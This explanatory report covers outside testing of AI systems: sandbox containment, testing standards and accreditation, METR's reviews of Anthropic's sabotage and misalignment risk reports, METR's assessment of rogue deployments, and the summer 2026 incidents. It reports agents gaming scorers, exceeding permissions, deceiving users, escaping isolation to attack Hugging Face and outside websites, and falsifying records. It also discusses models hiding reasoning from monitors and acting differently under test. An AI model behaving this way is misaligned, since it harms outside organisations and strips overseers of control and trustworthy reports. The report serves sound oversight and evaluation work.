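Electronics laboratories often run radio tests in a shielded room, so that the test signals do not disturb anyone outside and outside signals do not spoil the result. AI laboratories need the same two-way protection. An agent that can run programs and use a network could damage systems unrelated to the test, and an agent that can reach the internet might find the test answers there.

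Testers usually run an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own files, accounts and network. Unlike a window air conditioner in a shielded test room, a capable agent may try many ways out in pursuit of its task. Testers' mistakes matter too. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, a Country News account of the incidents of summer 2026, mentions one that followed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a commercial tester. OpenAI then promised to work with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers on shared practices for high-risk evaluations.

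A basic requirement for laboratories to contain the AI agents they test would be fairly easy to draft. Before a test, staff would close every unnecessary connection, give the agent only accounts made for the test, and try to break out of the sandbox themselves. During the test, someone would watch the network traffic and be able to stop the agent at once. Afterwards, staff would search the records for contact with outside systems and tell anyone affected. An inspector could check whether staff had taken these steps without knowing whether the test is a good measure of danger.

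Containing agents in a safer sandbox can make test results less representative of real use. In the joint exercise on fraud and leaks, the agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending a message, which kept the tests harmless. But a simulated search tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, returned errors when agents used the real site's ordinary search commands. Some agents also appeared to realise that the setting was artificial. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in the English tests alone, and in one the agent created a false identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. A laboratory should therefore report what its sandbox leaves out.

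### The standards now being written

The main international effort is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. Its overview, Part 2, came out in November 2025. According to ISO (2025), it applies an existing series on software testing to AI systems and uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests. It is a technical specification, a kind of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing. ETRI, a Korean research institute, says the work took more than five years.

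The other parts are less advanced. ISO (2026) has a draft of Part 3, on checking AI systems through methods such as mathematical proof and simulation. ISO registered Part 7, on red teaming, as a project in April 2025. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the commercial testing company SGS, listed it as under development in January. Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots because it covers systems that answer written prompts. By June 2026 ISO had approved the project and a working group had prepared a draft.

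National guidance comes out faster. In February 2026 NIST reported that its AI centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs and marks a fixed set of tasks. The Network's July guidance built on this document and still linked to the initial public draft.

Both documents deal with the part of AI testing that is easiest to standardise. The Network's guidance does not explain how to interpret results, and it does not cover agent tests, safeguard tests, tests of a model's tendencies or studies with human volunteers, which support most of the serious claims about safety. The Network started with automated tests because new laboratories will probably run those first, and it may address the other tests later.

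Companies are selling AI assurance services before the full set of standards is ready. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI, the British standards and certification company, now offers schemes for language model performance, high-risk biometrics and product risk management. A buyer should ask which published method, if any, was used to produce each result.

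### What accreditation already covers

At least one laboratory holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for an AI test. Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that the Korean institute added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its accredited scope in late 2024. This specification describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning programs that sort things into categories. The institute expected to be the first in south-eastern Korea to issue test reports under the specification, which suggests that laboratories elsewhere in the country were already doing so. Asia Business Daily also reports that a Korean industry forum designated the institute to test the quality of AI systems in July 2025.

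The accreditation is recognised abroad. ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, lists Korea's accreditor as a member of its mutual recognition arrangement for testing. The listing also covers organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials, so Korea already has the institutions it would need for a fuller system.

These tests suit ISO/IEC 17025 because their scope is narrow. GCA Korea's *Second General Meeting of the Industrial Artificial Intelligence International Certification Forum Held* describes the country's first AI test report based on an international standard, which Hyundai AutoEver received in June 2024 for a system that finds surface defects. A laboratory can show such a system pictures of scratched and unscratched parts and count its mistakes. People can agree on which parts are scratched, and there is no reason to expect the system to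 behave differently in a test.

Laboratories also assess biometric products against standards. *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026) reports that more laboratories are qualifying to do this, including for products that detect injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds fake images into an identity check.

Other accreditations with "AI" in the title cover different work. In June 2026 ANAB (2026) accredited a laboratory at the chip company Nvidia under ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard, to inspect robots and other machines built with Nvidia's own safety platform. UKAS, the British accreditor, has accredited BSI to certify how organisations manage AI, which involves reviewing their processes, not testing their models. LNE, the French laboratory, describes its AI tests in detail but doesn't mention ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for them.

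No laboratory is publicly known to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 to test whether a general-purpose model gives dangerous help, misbehaves as an agent or has safeguards that withstand attack.

### Whether accreditation should wait

Some people fear that accrediting laboratories now would lock in immature methods. A laboratory that has paid to validate a test and put it on its certificate has a reason to keep selling it, even after the test no longer suits newer models. Regulators may then write the same test into their rules. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models, and note that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems. The AI Security Institute also had early doubts about certification.

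Those doubts were about certifying models, though. An accreditor has to decide whether a laboratory can do a particular test properly, not whether a model is safe, and much of what makes a test proper is already clear. For example, a laboratory that checked its marking by hand on a sample of answers, and regularly ran a reference model with a known score, would probably have caught the mistakes behind the gap in the mathematics scores before anyone compared results.

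Accreditors have dealt with fast-changing fields before. Accredited laboratories test the cyber security of industrial products, where tools change constantly and laboratories sometimes have to report a result as "inconclusive". Some accreditors grant flexible scopes, which let a laboratory update its methods within set limits without reapplying each time. Similarly, under California's new law on verification organisations, applicants have to show expertise, independence and documented methods, even though there is no settled set of tests yet.

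The case for early accreditation is weaker when the test itself is in doubt, because a laboratory can only be competent at a particular task. An accreditor can watch staff run a novice trial and confirm that they assigned people at random and kept good records, but it has no reference result to show whether the trial measured the danger correctly. If two laboratories disagreed about whether a model had deliberately underperformed, the accreditor could not tell which was right.

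Accreditation bodies can and should accredit some work now, namely automated tests with fixed questions, record-keeping, containment and the management of conflicts of interest. Competence in reading test records could follow soon, because it could be measured with a true proficiency test. An organiser would plant known cases of cheating in a set of records and count how many each laboratory found. Tests of dangerous abilities, tendencies and safeguards should not be accredited until different laboratories can test the same model independently and get results that agree.

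Accreditation could freeze testing methods, which is a good reason to keep certificates short-term and let them lapse when a test becomes too easy. The greater danger is that buyers will think "accredited AI laboratory" means that everything the laboratory does has been approved. Accredited laboratories in other fields must mark any result that falls outside the scope of their accreditation. An AI laboratory should do the same when it reports a novice trial alongside a routine benchmark score.

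## How laboratories check a developer's own risk assessment

A laboratory can examine a developer's reasoning as well as its models. It reviews the developer's risk report, a written argument about how much risk the models pose, and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An unsupported conclusion may still be true, since a developer that tests carelessly may have built a harmless model.

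Such a review is most useful for claims that no single test can settle. In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. Nobody could observe the models in every situation they would meet, so Anthropic relied on test scores, the models' past behaviour and its own safeguards. METR checked how well these supported the claim. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but criticised how Anthropic had argued or described its position.

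### The steps of a review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began reviewing the report in August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft, and published its review in October.

Reviewers start by splitting the argument into claims small enough to check. Anthropic had described nine routes from sabotage to disaster, such as poisoning the training data of future models, hiding backdoors in code or distorting a government's decisions. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*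 (2025) grades each claim separately. It also grades the step from nine low risks to a low total, which needs its own check because nine independent risks of one in a thousand add up to almost one in a hundred.

Laboratories next find the evidence for each claim and check whether it is relevant. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR considered the two largely unrelated. It also thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. Anthropic had not reported results from such set-ups.

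Reviewers then look for threats that the developer left out, which is harder because the report gives them nothing to check. METR noticed that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could slow down or spoil individual safety experiments. A model that advises researchers could do as much damage by steering them towards the wrong experiments. More recently, the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report excludes cyber attacks from its main threats. In the report, Anthropic explicitly claims to have considered enough threats, but a reviewer can refute this only by thinking of one that is missing.

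Much of the evidence is not public, so reviewers have to ask for it. In 2025 METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behavior, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

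METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. Another was that METR had all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its own staff read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to question employees who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one such interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

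Anthropic changed one of its answers because METR asked for details. It had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. It then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction was important because a model that is penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down but still have them, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss them.

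Reviewers can also rerun the developer's tests or add new ones, but METR did little of this. It used time horizons it had already measured for other purposes. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but decided that the recordings did not resemble what the monitors were meant to detect. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models.

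Finally, the reviewers judge whether the conclusion follows and publish whether they agree with it. METR grades the reasoning and the evidence for each claim separately. A "significant" fault casts real doubt on one claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, while a "critical" fault would make METR disagree with the conclusion. METR's final list for the 2025 report had three significant faults and nine minor ones. An earlier version had six significant faults and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report.

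METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main criticism was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without reasoning about them in writing. The model might also recognise a test in this way and behave well because of it, leaving no written evidence of the reason. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, though that reason would weaken as models improved.

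### A doubtful claim in an argument that holds

In March 2026 METR reviewed the equivalent report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. METR saw the unredacted report and another internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives these grades to the four general claims:

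| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| An assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
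| Limits to the model's planning and hidden reasoning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The second and third claims have to be read together. METR agreed that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found none, but the search would be much weaker evidence if the model could hide such goals, and METR was uncertain whether it could. The overall conclusion still held because the fourth claim does not depend on the model's goals. Even a model with dangerous goals would have to carry out a long plan while being monitored, and METR agreed that Opus 4.6 would find this very difficult.

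METR had two main criticisms. First, it thought the model's awareness that it was being evaluated might have distorted the assessment, and the assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour that was found elsewhere. Second, it found little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. For this, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to catch a worrying new ability.

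Some objections were dropped or became less serious after private correspondence. Anthropic had used an automatic scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks but that people had looked over the rest by hand. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the skill and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

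METR also said Anthropic should have stated the assumption that no other large AI developer would begin to use Claude widely with poorer safeguards. If that happened, one part of Anthropic's argument, which covered similar future models as well as Opus 4.6, would be much weaker. Reviewers can thus identify a future event that should make readers reconsider a conclusion, even one that was sound when published.

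### Why the May review has two versions

METR's next review, in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had built, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR saw additional non-public material and used some information from its earlier work. This time METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it.

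Most of the criticism concerned another survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The small sample was probably a bigger problem than the missing answer. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and all 20 say no. By the calculation used earlier for the hospital agent, as many as 14% of all its employees might say yes. If one of the 20 had not replied but would have said yes, that upper bound would be about 22%. The missing answer matters, but even with all 20 answers, a sizeable minority of employees might disagree. Those who said no could also all be wrong about what the model could do.

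METR's more fundamental objection to the argument was that Anthropic had considered only what would happen if AI fully automated research. AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because better evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic could not have used the lack of public reports when deciding whether to release the model.

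METR published two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The original assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, accounts for the expected changes, including a correction to the miscounted answer. Even with those changes, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR recommends reading the original review.

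That recommendation is sensible, because readers can't tell how good the developer's work was before outsiders saw it if a laboratory publishes only its opinion of a corrected report. In October 2025 METR published a single review of the final draft, so most of the faults that Anthropic had already fixed appear only as numbers in a footnote. For the March review, METR published separate assessments of the two versions it had received, dated 11 February and 3 March.

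### Eight claims about misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much longer report. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. METR reviewed this part of the report on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not check it against other company records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), says that METR questioned the report's methodology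 but affirmed that the risk was low.

One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. It judges that each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them.

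Combining evidence in this way works if the four arguments could not all fail for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts with even odds that the problem exists, and each argument divides the odds by four. One argument lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, and four independent arguments lower it to about 0.4%. But if a single fault could undermine all four, such as the model behaving well whenever it might be under observation, the reader should stay much closer to 20%. A reviewer of any argument with this structure has to judge how independent its parts are, because test scores alone can't establish that.

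### The early-warning threshold

METR had far more information for its review of 5 November, which covered the August report's section on automated research. The review was part of a wider METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive other data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the other data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and conversations with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance to.

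Anthropic's early-warning threshold was AI doubling the pace of the company's progress, compared with the pace before AI helped with the research. Anthropic had claimed that AI was not yet doing this and that the catastrophic risk was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

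The disagreement was partly about wording. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

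Progress that used to take a year takes about 6.1 months at 1.97 times the old pace and six months at exactly twice the pace. That difference of about three days doesn't change the danger. The estimate is also far less precise than the threshold. If the figure of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, which would be quite good for something so hard to measure, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was two or more.

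Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold is a question about speed. For a catastrophe to follow, faster research would also have to produce a model with dangerous abilities, the company would have to overlook or mishandle them, and its safeguards would have to fail. Suppose that the chance of all this during the period under review was one in 1,000 if progress had at least doubled and one in 5,000 if it had not. With the same standard error, different estimates of the speed give these results:

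| Best estimate of the speed-up | Chance that it is at least 2 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 25% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1.97 | 46% | About 1 in 1,800 |
| 2.3 | 84% | About 1 in 1,150 |

The threshold goes from probably not crossed to very probably crossed, while the chance of catastrophe roughly doubles and never reaches one in 1,000. METR's two findings are therefore consistent. (The probabilities of catastrophe are made up, and people can reasonably disagree about whether one in 1,000 is low when the harm would be enormous.)

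An early-warning threshold should be set so that models cross it while the risk is still low, which leaves time to prepare. A developer should therefore not treat crossing the threshold as an admission that its models are dangerous. If it does, it has a reason to prefer whichever interpretation of uncertain data keeps its models below the threshold.

As in this example, many thresholds specify a number but not how sure anyone has to be that a model has reached it. Anthropic's public wording would be reasonable if the threshold counted as crossed only when the best estimate was above two, but METR's finding matters more if a plausible crossing is enough. A plausible crossing should be enough for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some extra checks, while a missed crossing could leave too little time to prepare.

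Even a careful review can be partly out of date when it is published. METR published its judgement 16 weeks after the date it applied to. Time horizons double in about that time at the rate METR reported in November, so the review was a reliable guide to the models of July but a much weaker one to the models Anthropic was using by the time of publication.

### Reviewing a method before the results

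In 2025 METR also reviewed experiments that OpenAI was running under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, while preparing gpt-oss, models that anyone can download. METR examined the method of the experiments more than a finished argument. That October it published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see whether the developer acted on the recommendations.

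Advice on testing methods is particularly valuable for downloadable models, because the developer can't recall the files once people have copied them, and anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. A reviewer who sees the test plan might ask whether the testers intend to train the model as hard as an attacker would. If the reviewer raises this only after the tests are finished, the developer has to repeat the work or release the model with the question unanswered.

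Anthropic's employee surveys show the value of an early review. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the answers offered, all of which Anthropic had decided before anyone filled in the survey. An outsider with the draft questionnaire could have raised most of these problems in an afternoon, and Anthropic could have fixed them easily. By May, METR could only give the results less weight and recommend a better survey next time.

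Reviewing the plan early also makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards. In March METR complained that Anthropic had made few predictions that a test could disprove about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and had never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. If a developer and a reviewer agree on these points in advance, they have less to argue about when the results come in.

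But a sound plan can still lead to an unsound conclusion, because the developer may depart from the plan, get an ambiguous result or claim more than the result supports. A reviewer who saw only the plan for Anthropic's survey could not have found the miscounted answer. A laboratory that helped design an experiment may also be reluctant to criticise it later, which would make its review less independent. One solution is for one laboratory to advise on the method and another to review the conclusion.

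### What reviews catch and what they miss

Reviewing a developer's arguments takes fewer resources than testing its models thoroughly. Three people wrote the October 2026 review from a single document, with no computing power for new experiments. METR's reviews have still uncovered problems that more tests would probably have missed: irrelevant evidence, missing threats, a counting error, overconfident wording, and a mistake about Anthropic's own training, which the company discovered because of METR's questions.

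The main weakness is that reviewers depend on information from the developer, which may be unaware of a problem itself. According to the August blog post, Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When it disclosed the gap, it revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer could have checked every step of the earlier argument and still accepted it, not knowing that one of the facts was wrong.

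Testing a safeguard can reveal weaknesses that a description of it leaves out. Two weeks after the March review, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities. The argument about Opus 4.6 had relied partly on monitoring. The vulnerabilities do not necessarily overturn METR's conclusion, but they suggest that a laboratory should both read about and attack the safeguards that an argument depends on most.

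Reviews also depend on judgement. Readers can see from METR's grades where the weaknesses are, but no formula combines "uncertain" on one claim and "mostly agree" on another into an overall verdict. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable, but METR's confidence in March, like its agreement in May, therefore rested partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. If a government had needed these reviews before release, the March opinion would have been less confident and the May one probably unfavourable.

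Five agreements in a row do not show that METR would recognise a false conclusion, because as far as anyone knows it has not yet been given one. The risk may simply have been low each time. To test this, a developer could plant a few serious faults in a copy of an old risk report, give it to two laboratories that had not seen the original, and count how many faults each one found. If the laboratories also disagreed about the conclusion, readers would learn how much a verdict depends on the reviewer rather than the evidence.

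## Assessing a whole company and investigating incidents

A review of a risk report starts from what the developer chose to include, and most tests cover one model shortly before its release. But a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and some models are never released. During internal use, a model can write the company's code, run experiments and help build its successor. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm from that use.

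*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks developers to publish policies for limiting the risks of internal use. It also calls for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public can be more confident that companies follow them. Another way to check compliance is to let an outside laboratory assess the whole company.

METR now recommends that such an assessment address three questions. What can be learned about the models' behaviour from incidents inside the company, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse? Could the company's own AI agents do serious harm without being caught? How much is AI speeding up the company's progress? The answers depend on the developer as well as the model, because the same model is more dangerous at a company that gives it access to more systems and checks less of its work.

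### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also answered questions about matters that testing a model cannot reveal, such as how its staff used AI, how it monitored its agents and how fast its models were improving.

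METR ran its own evaluations and combined the results with this information and published research. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published a joint report in May. The companies could not veto it, but they could redact their own information or leave the pilot silently.

The main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, copies of a coding agent might keep working on the company's computers after staff believe the copies have stopped. METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity.

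**Means** are the harmful actions that agents can take. METR tested these with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes one benchmark, MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent's actions.

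**Motive** concerns whether agents would attempt harmful actions. METR gave little weight to tests of tendency and to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. It relied more on real incidents, drawn from published documents, private reports by companies and cheating in METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a total of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR separately rated how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits in each incident and how much it did to avoid detection.

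In these incidents, agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent could start a rogue deployment merely to get more computing time for a task it could not otherwise complete.

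**Opportunity** depends on the company's safeguards. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so anyone reading that reasoning had a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR based this finding partly on confidential information about how the companies had designed and trained their models. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and had weaknesses.

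METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made it a priority to shut it down. Their poor results on stealth and strategy probably explain much of why they would have struggled to protect a deployment after starting it.

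This conclusion is more useful to a policymaker than a score on one model, because it describes a specific danger and what would still stop it. METR considers it a firmer limit on the risk than its earlier projects could provide. However, one reader may take "plausibly" to mean a 5% chance and another a 50% chance. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the conclusion doesn't show which of the four most needs to improve.

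The conclusion, like METR's reviews of risk reports, was soon out of date. METR published it nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It therefore designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of product launches, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

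METR's website lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. The dates match those of its study of Anthropic, which was much narrower than the spring pilot. METR studied this one company to find out how much faster it was improving its models and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. This matters because a company whose AI does much of the research could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its staff or a government had planned for.

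Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. The internal data it used covered benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says METR also reviewed employee surveys. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a list that includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

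Benchmarks show how much the models improved but not why. Employees can describe how they use AI but are poor judges of how much time it saves. Figures on computing power help to rule out the possibility that models improved faster simply because Anthropic started to train them on many more chips.

METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth in the earlier period. Its final judgement, for which the earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, also drew on other evidence:

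| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% range is narrower than the range of results from other reasonable analyses. As with the joint testing exercises, the choice of method affects the result more than chance variation does. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

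Access to unreleased models' scores raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could be explained by one unusually large advance, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation hard to defend.

The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

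Whether Anthropic has crossed its own early-warning threshold can depend on that 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. A rule that requires AI by itself to double the pace would not yet apply, but a rule that requires a doubled pace mainly because of AI would.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's policy in the second way, so that the threshold is met if overall progress has doubled and automated research could plausibly be the reason. On that reading, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

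Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes their finding a little more credible. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks too.

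The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out that condition when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Models have improved most on work that a program can check, so if progress on benchmarks has doubled, progress across everything a company or a criminal might want from a model may have increased by much less.

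### The incidents of summer 2026

Sometimes an incident is the first sign of a risk. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cyber security test on thousands of AI agents at once. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a highly persistent internal model. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

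Many of these agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

A separate group of incidents involved Irregular, the commercial tester. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's cyber tests. In the case OpenAI describes, somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the model used a basic security flaw to attack a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation.

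Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has fixed the problems, notified those affected and added safeguards, though its audit was still under way at the time of writing. The company was investigating its own mistakes, an arrangement that outside testing exists to avoid. When a laboratory's error contributes to an incident, someone other than the laboratory or its client should establish the cause.

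### What METR investigated and what it needed

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident while it was still investigating. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did and in what order, how they collaborated, why they joined the attack and how they tried to falsify their own records.

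The investigation relied on a copy of the messages and files that the agents had posted, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Investigators needed the reasoning to judge motive, because from the attack alone they could easily have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The transcripts also showed that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

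OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back in early August. In their second report, they noted that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set for a third visit in mid-August. On that visit, the investigators learned that a word used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

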